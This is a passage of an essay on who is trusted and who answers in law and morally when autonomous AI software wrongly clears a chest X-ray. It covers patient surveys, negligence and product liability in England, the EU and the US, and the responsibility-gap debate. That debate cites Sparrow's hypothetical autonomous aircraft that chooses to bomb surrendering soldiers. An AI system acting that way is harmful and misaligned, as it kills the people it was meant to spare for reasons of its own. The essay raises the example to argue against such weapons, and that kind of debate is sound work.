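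Responsibility mattered most, accounting for 46.8% of the total weight, compared with 27.3% for explanation, 14.8% for whether someone had tested the system for discrimination, and 6.6% for performance. On the scale the researchers used to score preferences, making the system rather than a physician responsible lowered the score by 3.8 points. Improving the system's performance from "equally good" as a physician's to "significantly better" raised the score by about 0.6 points, less than a sixth of that drop.

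The study's design exaggerates the contrast, so the result supports the assurance account less strongly than it seems to. No system in the study performed worse than a physician, so people never had to choose between a responsible doctor and an accurate machine. Ploug and colleagues accept that including worse systems would probably have increased the weight of performance. The descriptions of performance were also vague, with no numbers, while responsibility switched completely from a physician to a machine. Some respondents may also have taken "system responsible for decision" to mean that no doctor would look at the case, in which case their answers may partly reflect worry about uncaught errors.

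The balance was different when researchers included AI systems that performed poorly. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic with a rash, where a booth would photograph it and an AI model would give an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one visit from each pair and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. The visits varied at random in how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, who had approved the system and what data its developers had trained it on.

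A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner, AI that matched one added 19.1 points, and AI that was better than a specialist added 32.5. Accuracy therefore had the larger effect overall, but much of that effect came from avoiding a bad system. Improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than having a clinician there. The two experiments are easier to reconcile if people insist on a reasonable level of accuracy and, once they have it, care more about having a human involved than about further improvement.

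The results also support the idea that institutions can earn trust. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital group, each added 11.1 points, and certification by the local hospital added 7.8. Together these come to 30 points, more than the clinician's 18.4, although the analysis averaged each effect over all the other features and did not test this combination. However, people may have taken the certificates as further evidence of accuracy, because a certificate mostly shows that somebody competent has examined the system, not who will answer to the patient for a mistake.

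Bracic and colleagues varied whether a clinician was present, but did not separately test whether anyone took ownership of the result. A clinician in the room might correct the machine, explain the diagnosis or reassure the patient without adopting the judgement. A better test of ownership would describe two all-clears with the same known error rate, both produced by software with no human reading the scan. For only one of them, a named doctor or hospital would promise to explain the result and respond if it proved wrong. Neither Bracic's group nor Ploug's made this comparison, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the effect comes from ownership alone.

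### When the machine and the radiologist disagree

Two experiments about scans tested a different situation, in which patients learn that the software and the radiologist disagree. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay (2025) randomly assigned 1,606 US adults to four groups and asked them to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. In one group, a radiologist alone reported a 7-millimetre nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer and recommended another scan in six months. In another, AI agreed with the radiologist. In the other two, they disagreed, with either the AI or the radiologist reporting a 9-millimetre nodule with a 5–15% risk and recommending more tests at once.

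On a scale from 1 to 6, people's agreement with the radiologist averaged 4.57 when there was no AI and 4.55 when the AI agreed, so an AI's support for a radiologist's reassuring result did not measurably increase agreement. Agreement fell to 4.01 when the radiologist was less worried than the AI. Only 47.9% of this group chose to follow the radiologist's advice to wait, compared with 63% of those who heard from a radiologist alone. When the radiologist was more worried than the AI, agreement was 4.63 and 64.5% followed the advice, about the same as with no AI.

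The machine's warning made people doubt a radiologist's reassurance, which would not be expected if they trusted only assurances from a person. They seem to have treated the warning as evidence, which fits the accuracy account. But reassurance from the machine did not make them doubt a radiologist's warning. People were probably being cautious about cancer, since they leaned towards the more worrying reading in both cases. That caution would make an all-clear harder to believe than a warning, whoever issued it. A radiologist was involved in all four groups, so the experiment did not test how people would respond to an all-clear from a machine alone.

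EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* describes a sharper reaction among 600 women having routine mammograms in Milan. Researchers randomly gave each woman one of four imaginary reports. Trust in the radiologist averaged 90.1 on a 100-point scale with a standard report and 73.0 when the report disclosed that AI disagreed. The share of women who felt anxious rose from 16% to 58%, and the share who would seek a second opinion from 8.7% to 50%. More would also consider legal action, a reaction researchers have studied further with mock juries.

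The fourth version of the report disclosed the same disagreement but added a few sentences explaining it. This largely preserved trust in the radiologist without any conversation with a doctor, and only 25.3% of the women felt anxious. Beger cites a study that similarly found people trusted an AI system more after a mistake if they received a plausible reason for it. Explanation seems to matter to patients even when it does not come from a person they know. In Milan, though, the note explained a disagreement that a radiologist had already considered, which a note on a machine's all-clear could not do.

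### How far can these answers be trusted?

Nearly all this evidence comes from people imagining a situation. In a review of 32 studies of British attitudes to AI in healthcare, summarised by the UK government, human oversight was the condition people mentioned most consistently. But most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, and many had small or unrepresentative samples. Someone who imagines having a rash can ask for a doctor without worrying about an illness or waiting for an appointment, whereas a real patient might have to wait weeks to see one.

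Many respondents are also unfamiliar with what they are judging. Fewer than half of the people in the Royal College of Radiologists' poll had heard of AI being used in healthcare. Overall, 40% were comfortable with it, compared with 76% of those who were very familiar with AI. People who like a technology are more likely to learn about it, so this does not show that familiarity would make the others comfortable. In the King's College London survey, 8% of people knew that a health professional had used an AI chatbot during their own consultation, and 54% of them had been comfortable with it. Of the rest, only 24% thought they would be comfortable. The group with experience contained just 171 people, and a professional was still present in every case.

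People's behaviour can look very different from their survey answers. According to the same poll, 15% of the public have asked an AI chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a general practitioner or another NHS service. Among people who had used AI for health advice, 21% had at some point decided against seeking professional help because of something a chatbot said, in effect acting on reassurance that no clinician had given or checked. Convenience was the most common reason for using a chatbot, and a quarter of users said they were waiting too long for NHS services.

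These decisions may have concerned minor complaints, and the survey did not cover whether people would have trusted a chatbot about a possible cancer. Even so, the decisions suggest that people will rely on a machine with no answerable person behind it when it is quick and the alternative is slow. A health service might therefore introduce autonomous reporting and see few patients object, even though most had opposed it in polls. This would not prove that patients trusted it, since they might not know that no one had read the scan.

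There is also evidence that people's trust in doctors depends on how well they expect the doctor to perform. The King's College London survey asked half its sample whether they would trust AI or "a doctor" more to get the right outcome in various tasks. The other half compared AI with a doctor at the end of a long and busy shift. For detecting skin cancer from photographs, the task most like reading a scan, 51% of the first group trusted the doctor more, compared with 40% of the second. A tired doctor is just as answerable as a rested one, so the difference must come mainly from a fear of mistakes, as the accuracy account would predict.

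Together, the studies make it likely that most people would trust an all-clear less if they knew that no clinician had read the scan, but they do not establish that this is because nobody stands behind the result. Some respondents probably doubted that the machine was as accurate as a doctor, as claimed, and others may have thought that a doctor and a machine together would be more accurate than either alone. Ploug's results are the best evidence that responsibility matters in itself, but they depend on a question that people could have understood in several ways.

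### What could the smoker ask?

Patients usually cannot check whether a result is accurate, so they rely heavily on what others can tell them about it. The smoker might first ask whether a person had looked at the X-ray. The general practitioner could answer only if the result made this clear, and would otherwise have to ask the hospital's imaging department. In the King's College London survey, 58% of respondents thought that patients should be told in advance, and be able to opt out, when AI reviews X-rays and flags concerns for a professional to assess. The NHS has no duty to offer this opt-out when AI only helps clinicians. The smoker could have a stronger claim, because data protection law gives people a right to refuse significant decisions made by a machine alone.

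A more urgent question is whether the smoker needs a CT scan despite the clear X-ray. The general practitioner can answer this without knowing anything about the software, but after an all-clear with no further comment, the smoker may have to ask about it.

The smoker would have to ask the hospital other questions, such as how often the system misses cancer in people with similar symptoms. The person responsible for monitoring the system should at least know its overall error rate. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* lists further questions about responsibility for an AI service that apply equally well to scan reporting: who decides which cases the system may handle, who watches for failures, who reviews a result that a patient disputes, and who supports the patient afterwards. A hospital that could name someone for each of these would be offering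 assurance about its service, though not about the smoker's lungs.

If the smoker wanted a person's judgement on this X-ray, the hospital could ask a radiologist to read it and explain the conclusion, but somebody would have to request this first.

All this depends on the smoker being doubtful enough to ask. Lower trust in an all-clear has drawbacks for most patients, who may worry needlessly or take up appointments for a second opinion, but it could lead to the CT scan for the smoker. If a hospital persuaded patients to trust its all-clears without telling them what a clear X-ray can miss, someone with a cough and weight loss would be less likely to come back.

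## Who answers in law when a machine's all-clear is wrong?

Suppose the smoker's X-ray did show a tumour. The software scored it below the threshold, the hospital sent the all-clear, and the general practitioner did nothing more. A year later the smoker starts coughing up blood, and a CT scan shows lung cancer. A radiologist opens the old X-ray and sees the tumour straight away.

The smoker lives in England, where radiation law still rules out an unsigned all-clear, so assume that the government has dropped that requirement and changed nothing else. (If a hospital sent the all-clear today, its breach of the rule would be good evidence of carelessness.) Few cases about harm from AI have reached the courts. The best guide is a statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, issued in July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability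 for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, set out how existing law applies to harm that nobody intended. The statement does not bind judges, but courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier ones on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the statement concluded England needs no special regime for AI, because contract, negligence and product liability can already deal with such harm. The statement also confirmed that an AI system is not a legal person, so the smoker cannot sue the software and has to find a person or organisation that is liable for what it did.

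### What the smoker has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused them harm. For professionals, the standard comes from *Bolam* (1957) and *Bolitho* (1997). A doctor who did what a responsible body of colleagues would have done is not negligent, unless the judge finds that the colleagues' view does not withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that this test will remain central when clinicians use AI.

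English judges have applied it to wrong all-clears. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), three women developed cervical cancer after screeners reported their smears as negative. The courts asked what was visible on each slide and whether a reasonably careful screener could have called it negative without "absolute confidence", and they found for the women. If a radiologist had cleared the smoker's X-ray, a judge could ask the same questions, and such an obvious tumour would make the claim strong. When software has cleared the X-ray, the judge can still establish what was visible, but there is no reader whose care the court can assess.

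The smoker must also show that an earlier diagnosis would probably have led to a better outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor mistook a cancerous lump for a harmless one, and the delay cut the patient's chance of living ten years free of disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for the lost chance, because his chance had been below 50% from the start. On this reasoning, a smoker whose chance of a cure fell from 60% to 30% could win, but one whose chance fell from 45% to 15% could not. The same rule would apply if a radiologist had made the mistake.

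### The general practitioner

The smoker's doctor plainly owed a duty of care and was the only clinician who handled the result. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, advises clinicians in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* to check that any AI result is clinically appropriate before acting on it. A general practitioner usually cannot check the reading of an X-ray, but can check whether "nothing found" makes sense for a smoker who is losing weight.

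The smoker would argue that no responsible doctor would have stopped investigating after a normal X-ray result, because it does not rule out lung cancer. This claim would be no weaker if the tumour had been invisible on the X-ray, because it does not depend on the software's mistake.

The claim against the doctor could fail if the doctor asked the smoker to come back in three weeks and the smoker didn't, or if other responsible doctors would have been satisfied with the result. Clyde & Co's lawyers say the more difficult scenario is one where a clinician reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong. The clinician would then deny any breach of duty, and the patient would have to look for somebody else to sue. The wording of the all-clear could be decisive. A radiologist's report might have recommended a CT scan, and a doctor who ignored that advice would be hard to defend. The patient has a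 weaker claim against a doctor who received only an all-clear.

### The hospital

NHS Resolution thinks patients are far more likely to sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the company that made the software. A hospital can pay, because NHS Resolution's indemnity schemes cover care that involves AI. It also has a non-delegable duty under English law, which means it cannot pass its responsibility for patients on to a contractor. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it undertook to provide.

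The hospital's duty is to see that whoever does the work takes reasonable care, so it does not guarantee the smoker compensation. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), about a pupil injured in a swimming lesson run by contractors, the Supreme Court held that an education authority could be liable if the contractors were careless. It did not make the authority liable for every accident. The smoker would therefore have to show that somebody at the hospital or the developer had been careless. The smoker could not treat the software as a careless employee, because an employer answers only for wrongs done by people.

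The claim would then be about decisions the hospital made months before the X-ray. Perhaps it bought the software without proper checks, set the threshold too high, or failed to notice that performance had slipped. The smoker's best argument is probably that no reasonable hospital would let software with no access to the patient's history clear someone with a cough and weight loss. NHS Resolution expects disputes about whether staff disregarded a system's known limitations, and the makers of such software openly admit this one.

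If the hospital had confined the software to suitable patients and monitored it properly, it would have a good defence. It could cite the Danish study in which ChestLink missed far fewer critical findings than the hospitals' own reports did. Experts would agree that choosing the software was reasonable, and might add that it had saved lives, even though any radiologist would have seen this particular tumour. The smoker could therefore lose a claim against the hospital that would probably have succeeded against a radiologist who missed the same tumour, because the hospital's care in using the software for patients in general would excuse its mistake on one scan.

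A judge might avoid this result by holding the software to the standard of a competent radiologist. On this view, the smoker was entitled to a careful reading of the X-ray, and the hospital should not be able to lower that standard by changing how it provides the reading. The objection is that the hospital would then have to pay for mistakes even when nobody was careless, which amounts to strict liability. The taskforce's example is consistent with either view.

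The gap is also narrower than it may seem. If the tumour had been so faint that a careful radiologist might have missed it, the smoker would have had no claim against a radiologist either. Patients are worse off with software mainly when it is good overall but misses something obvious.

Whatever standard applies, the smoker needs evidence that only others hold. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which tools and versions they used at any time, and how they monitored changes in performance. A hospital that kept no such records might not benefit from their absence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a deafness case, the employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view the claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's breach has made proof difficult. The taskforce suggests that judges might do the same if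 a developer ought to have recorded what went into a system but did not.

### The manufacturer

The smoker could sue the software company for negligence, but would first have to show that the company owed patients a duty of care. According to Mandagere, the taskforce thinks that a developer may owe one if it should have known that errors in reading scans were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. The last condition assumes that a radiologist will look at the scan. A company that sells software to replace the radiologist knows that nobody will catch the software's errors, which makes the argument for a duty stronger.

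Proving a breach is harder. Such software derives its rules for recognising a tumour from thousands of example images, rather than having engineers write them. A court would therefore examine how the company chose those images and tested the result. The claim may fail if a reasonable programmer could not have predicted the error. But the company could not easily blame the software's unpredictability. The taskforce compares an autonomous system with a child, whose deliberate acts do not usually release a careless adult from liability.

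Scan reporting is easier to investigate than many other uses of AI because the X-ray is still in the archive and unchanged software will give it the same score again. The taskforce notes that experts can sometimes fill gaps in the evidence by experiment. Here they could run the original version on the image at the original threshold, then test it on similar tumours to see whether it had a weakness that the company should have found. These tests would show that the software missed the tumour, and perhaps how often it misses similar ones, but not necessarily that a careful company would have done better.

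The manufacturer would also rely on its instructions for use, which for software sold as decision support normally require a qualified professional to review every output and remain responsible for the diagnosis. If the hospital removed the radiologist anyway, the company could fairly say that the hospital had misused its product, and the smoker would have a much better claim against the hospital. If the company has certified its software for autonomous reporting, the same instruction would assign responsibility to a professional the software is designed to replace. The only doctor still involved would be the general practitioner, who never saw the X-ray.

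Product liability avoids these difficulties because the patient does not have to prove that anybody was careless. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable if its product was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect and the defect caused injury. *AI Arriving?*, by Capsticks, a law firm that acts for health bodies, stresses that a producer cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

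The Act was written for physical goods, however, and probably doesn't cover software sold separately. Clyde & Co's lawyers think it might cover radiology equipment with AI built in. The smoker's rights could therefore depend on whether the hospital received the program inside an X-ray machine or downloaded it, even if the code was identical. ChestLink and similar products work on images from the hospital's archive, so the Act probably wouldn't protect the smoker.

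Medical Protection, which has an interest in moving claims away from doctors, argues that this loophole leaves NHS staff "unfairly exposed", according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members represent injured patients, also dislikes the loophole because it worries that claimants will have to pursue expensive cases against foreign software companies. Oxipit is Lithuanian and Vara is German, so an English patient could easily have to bring such a case.

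The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, has begun its first review of product liability in almost 50 years, focusing particularly on digital products and AI, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. In July, Clyde & Co expected a public consultation before the end of 2026. Any change in the law will come later and probably won't help people who have already been harmed.

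Even if software counted as a product, the smoker would have to show that it was defective. No screening method finds every cancer, and the company would argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection from a product with a published error rate. English cases support both sides. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the judge held that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective although nobody could have detected the virus at the time. But the infected bags differed from the normal ones, whereas every hospital receives the same program. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), about a hip implant that broke, the judge weighed the risks of the whole design against its benefits and found no defect. Software that missed one tumour but found hundreds of others seems more like the implant.

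### The radiologist who never saw the X-ray

A hospital with autonomous reporting would still employ radiologists, and one might have been on duty when the software cleared the smoker's X-ray. That radiologist did not receive the image or decide anything about it, and probably owed the smoker no duty to read it. A claim against that radiologist over the missed tumour would almost certainly fail.

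The smoker could, however, try to prove carelessness by a radiologist who chose the system, approved the threshold or was responsible for checking a sample of its results. Proving this would establish the human fault that the claim against the hospital needs. It would not increase the compensation, because the hospital has to pay for its employees' negligence and the NHS scheme covers it. A radiologist who signed the all-clear without opening the image, as may happen in Vilnius, would be much easier to sue than one who had no part in it.

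Automating radiologists' work could also expose those who remain to a new kind of claim, for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who misses a tumour without AI's help. If the system is good at finding tumours and there is no logical reason not to use it, the radiologist might be negligent. Until hospitals adopt autonomous reporting, radiologists may therefore have to justify both following software and ignoring it.

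After the patient's claim, the hospital and the developer may argue about who bears the cost. A hospital that pays can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the developer is also liable for the same harm. If the software is not a product and the developer was not careless, the hospital can recover money only through its contract. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to require suppliers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree with them how money would be recovered. It also warns that hospitals that agree to carry the risk themselves may take on extra liability.

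### New rules in the EU

In the EU, the smoker's claim against the manufacturer would be much stronger. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Software on the market before then stays under the 1985 directive, which does not specify whether software is a product. Two patients who received the same wrong all-clear in 2027 could therefore have different rights, depending on when their hospital's version went on the market. Lawyers are likely to disagree about how large an update must be to count as a new product.

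The patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but the directive makes each step easier. Once the patient has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which would include test results for tumours like this one. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

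A company whose software is made to interpret X-rays is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that an all-clear is only information, because the EU's product liability directive now covers software and names developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The company could cite a 2021 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes.

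What counts as a defect is less certain. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the company presented it and how it foresaw people using it. If a company advertises software as safe enough to replace a radiologist, patients can reasonably expect it to find a tumour that any radiologist would see. A warning in the instructions cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A judge could still decide that a rare miss does not make a system defective if it makes fewer errors overall. There is no case law under the directive yet, and how courts settle this point may determine whether it closes the gap for patients like the smoker.

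NHS Resolution warns that current British product law may not cover delayed harm, and that a missed diagnosis may take years to come to light. In both Britain and the EU, the right to claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, but the EU's new directive extends this to 25 years for injuries that were slow to appear.

The directive does little about hospitals, because they provide a service. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove that somebody was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, as Ashurst's *AI* also notes, so claims against hospitals still depend on each country's law.

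These laws differ a good deal. In Italy, a 2017 statute makes hospitals liable in contract, so once a patient shows that the care caused the harm, the hospital must prove that it performed properly. In Germany, the Civil Code presumes an error when harm comes from a risk the provider could fully control, and judges have applied this to equipment. France goes furthest, making public hospitals liable without fault for defective equipment they use on patients. The Court of Justice allowed this rule in 2011, in the case of a boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery. If French judges treat reporting software like the mattress, a patient could claim against a public hospital without proving carelessness, and the hospital would be left to recover the money from the company.

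*Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026), a joint opinion by the Spanish Bioethics Committee and the Portuguese and Italian ethics councils, describes each country's liability model separately. It also discusses a "liability sandbox", which appears to mean testing new rules on a limited scale before adopting them everywhere.

The EU's AI Act does not itself provide compensation, but it could indirectly help a patient claim it. The Act will require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use the systems to assign competent people to the task. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. The oversight duty starts on 2 August 2028 for medical devices, so a patient who received a wrong all-clear before then could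 not use a breach of it in this way.

### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

Data protection law instead restricts the use of machines before anything has gone wrong. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation can base such a decision on health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case must have suitable safeguards.

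An all-clear that ends the investigation probably counts as an automated decision, even if the hospital argues that the software decided nothing because the general practitioner chose what to do next. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used when deciding on loans. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A general practitioner who has only the words "nothing found" is in much the same position as the lender.

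The UK rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations now have more freedom to let machines make significant decisions alone, provided they tell people and let them put their side, get a human to intervene and contest the result. But the old restriction still largely applies to decisions that use health data. An NHS hospital would need either the smoker's explicit consent or legal authority justified by a substantial public interest. If the government changed the radiation regulations to permit autonomous reporting, it would probably have to provide that authority as well.

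The 2025 Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". A general practitioner who reconsidered the smoker's symptoms before accepting the result might count as meaningfully involved in the treatment decision, but somebody who never looked at the image is harder to regard as meaningfully involved in interpreting it. NHS Resolution tells hospitals that evidence of how they control automated decisions may be important in a negligence claim.

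These rights would have helped the smoker most on the day of the all-clear, because a radiologist who reread the X-ray on request would have found the tumour a year earlier. A year later, the smoker could claim compensation for a breach of the rules, arguing that a person would have read the image if the hospital had obeyed them. The smoker would not have to prove that the software was defective or that anybody had chosen it carelessly. But the argument is untested and works only if the hospital broke the rules. A patient who had ticked a consent box, or who knew about the right to human review but had not used it, would have little basis for a complaint under this law.

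### The American signature

In the United States, a patient with a missed tumour normally sues the physician who signed the report. State malpractice law asks whether that physician read the scan as a reasonably careful radiologist would have, and the physician remains answerable even when using AI. Many American radiologists work for independent groups with their own insurance, so the signature often determines whose insurer pays as well as whose judgement the court examines. In the NHS, the hospital's indemnity scheme pays even if no one can identify the employee at fault.

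Taking away the signature would therefore remove more of the patient's legal options in the US than in England. The patient could still sue the hospital for choosing or supervising the system carelessly, but would face the same difficulties as the smoker. American hospitals often argue that they are not responsible for independent radiologists, but they could hardly argue this about software they had bought.

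The patient could also sue the manufacturer. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, American companies usually meet their duty to warn about a medical device by warning the physician who uses it. The doctrine makes little sense when software produces the result without a physician. The company might also argue that federal approval protects it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Most imaging software has reached the market by a quicker route, based on similarity to existing devices, and *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left claims over such devices largely open. American judges disagree about whether software is a product.

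An American smoker may do better on one point. Many states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival, even when the chance was below 50% to begin with, so a patient like Mr Gregg could recover some damages there.

In the economics paper *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) points out that developers can respond to liability rules by designing the record on which a later case will depend. Chan calls this "algorithmic defensive design". In scan reporting, a company might attach "consider CT if symptoms persist" to every all-clear. The advice would be right for the smoker, but a general practitioner who saw it on thousands of results would soon stop noticing it, and it might mainly shift the blame. Chan considers several remedies, including making the whole enterprise liable and compensating patients without proof of fault, and concludes that the best rule depends on the circumstances.

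### What the UK plans to change

In January 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists asked for a national deliberation on liability among patients, doctors, hospitals, regulators and industry. The College reported that some of its members expect that a clinician will always bear some responsibility, however much of the decision the software makes. Under other models it listed for discussion, the manufacturer could share liability with the hospital or the government, or bear all of it when a system works autonomously. Only the last model deals specifically with the smoker's case. It would give the patient a single defendant, but the claim could still fail unless the model also removed the need to prove fault or a defect.

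The College wanted the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to lead the deliberation. The Commission had already asked for evidence and received 761 responses, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* (2026). Respondents found the legal framework inadequate and described great uncertainty about how liability divides between hospitals, developers and regulators. Patient Safety Learning reports a strong consensus that accountability should not rest with one person or institution. Within that consensus, patients wanted gaps in accountability closed, while health professionals stressed that clinicians should remain accountable. Sharing responsibility more widely could satisfy both groups, but it could also leave the smoker with four defendants who blame one another.

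The Commission's final report, published on 10 September 2026, recommends that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out which risk controls and regulatory duties each side takes on. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the Commission's concern that front-line staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, from the technology industry's trade body, techUK, welcomes the principle that nobody should be responsible for something they cannot understand, control or act on. Under that principle, neither the general practitioner nor the absent radiologist should answer for the software's reading.

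Clearer contracts would help a hospital recover money from its supplier. They would do less for the smoker, who is not a party to them and must still win a claim before the hospital has anything to recover. On patients' own claims, the Commission recommends that the Department of Health and Social Care bring together health organisations from across the UK to ensure that patients have redress if their care falls below what they could reasonably expect. That wording is close to the existing test for negligence. If "care" means the hospital's choice and supervision of the software, a patient harmed by a well-run system would still get nothing. The recommendation could fill that gap if "care" means the reading of the individual X-ray.

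Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said that patients had asked for "clear accountability if things go wrong" and that the recommendations deliver it, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) from the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley, deputy medical director of Medical Protection, welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing blame for errors they could not control. But she was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendation on product liability law. Medical Protection would benefit from reform of that law, but she is right that it matters. Without reform, an English patient harmed by standalone software will usually have to prove carelessness,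 while a patient in Vilnius or Berlin may not.

The government confirmed on 6 October that it would take forward all the Commission's recommendations, according to *AI In Healthcare* (2026), by another law firm, Gowling WLG. The MHRA plans a working group to clarify the responsibilities of manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators, and has promised a detailed plan by spring 2027. Burges Salmon lists the group's members as the health department, the Care Quality Commission, NHS Resolution, the professional regulators and unnamed "other bodies". The College had asked for patients and manufacturers to take part, since patients would bring the claims and manufacturers might have to pay them.

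## Is anyone morally to blame for the error?

Even if the hospital settles the smoker's claim, the smoker may want to know who did something wrong. A settlement doesn't show this, because a hospital may have to pay for a mistake that was nobody's fault, and a manager who chose the software carelessly may never appear in the case.

Some philosophers think that when a learning machine makes the mistake, there may be nobody the smoker could fairly blame. They call this a responsibility gap. It is narrower than an accountability gap, because the hospital could still owe the smoker an explanation and compensation even if nobody there deserved blame.

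### The argument for a gap

People normally divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its operator. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a candle. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Instructions tell the operator how a machine will behave, which gives the operator control over it, and responsibility goes with control. Writing in 2004, Matthias argued that learning machines upset this arrangement because nobody can specify in advance everything they will do. With a step about the machine itself that Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, defended at length, the argument runs as follows:

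1. We can fairly blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. When a learning system makes a particular error, neither its maker nor its user controlled or foresaw that error.
3. Nobody can meaningfully blame the system.
4. So nobody is to blame for the error.

One of Matthias's examples, close to the smoker's case, is software that looked for cancer cells in microscope images of lung biopsies, for use in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers had made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks nobody could justly hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if users knew the software's limits, since the programmer had done everything possible to prevent the more dangerous error. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the software was meant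 for places that have no expert.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The aircraft made no targeting error and had reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He asks whom we should put on trial. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they could not predict what it would learn. The officer who launched it did not control its choice. The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody could punish it. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to bear the blame. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because somebody must be responsible for each death in a war, and the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted.

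That conclusion depends on the ethics of war. A hospital is not trying to harm the smoker, and most people accept that patients sometimes die after a mistake that nobody deserves blame for. But the smoker's family could reasonably ask the same two questions as the soldiers' relatives.

### Does the argument fit the missed tumour?

The easiest step to accept is that the machine is not to blame. Contaldo, Pasceri and colleagues (2024), in *AI in Radiology*, distinguish accounting for a system's inputs and outputs, which a program might do, from being culpable, which requires free will and consciousness. The smoker could not sensibly resent the software that cleared the X-ray, even if it kept a perfect log.

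The first premise is too strong, because we often blame people for harm they did not foresee. If a radiologist misses an obvious tumour while reading messages on a phone, we blame them even though they did not know it was there, because they would have seen it if they had been paying attention. The premise should therefore be about what people could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

That change makes the second premise much harder to defend for scan reporting, because the people who ran the service had a good deal of control over what the software missed. In the 2024 Danish study, a one-point change in the sensitivity setting determined whether the software flagged one woman's tumour. A manager who chose the lower setting would have given her an all-clear without knowing about her.

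Matthias's argument also works best for machines that keep learning while people use them, such as a lift system that makes mistakes as it adapts to the traffic in its building. If the smoker's hospital used a fixed version of its software, the company could have tested that exact program on as many old X-rays as it liked. Matthias says that even an unchanging neural network is a black box, which people can understand only by testing it. But testing is also how people find out whether most drugs are safe, and we don't usually conclude that nobody is responsible for what a drug does.

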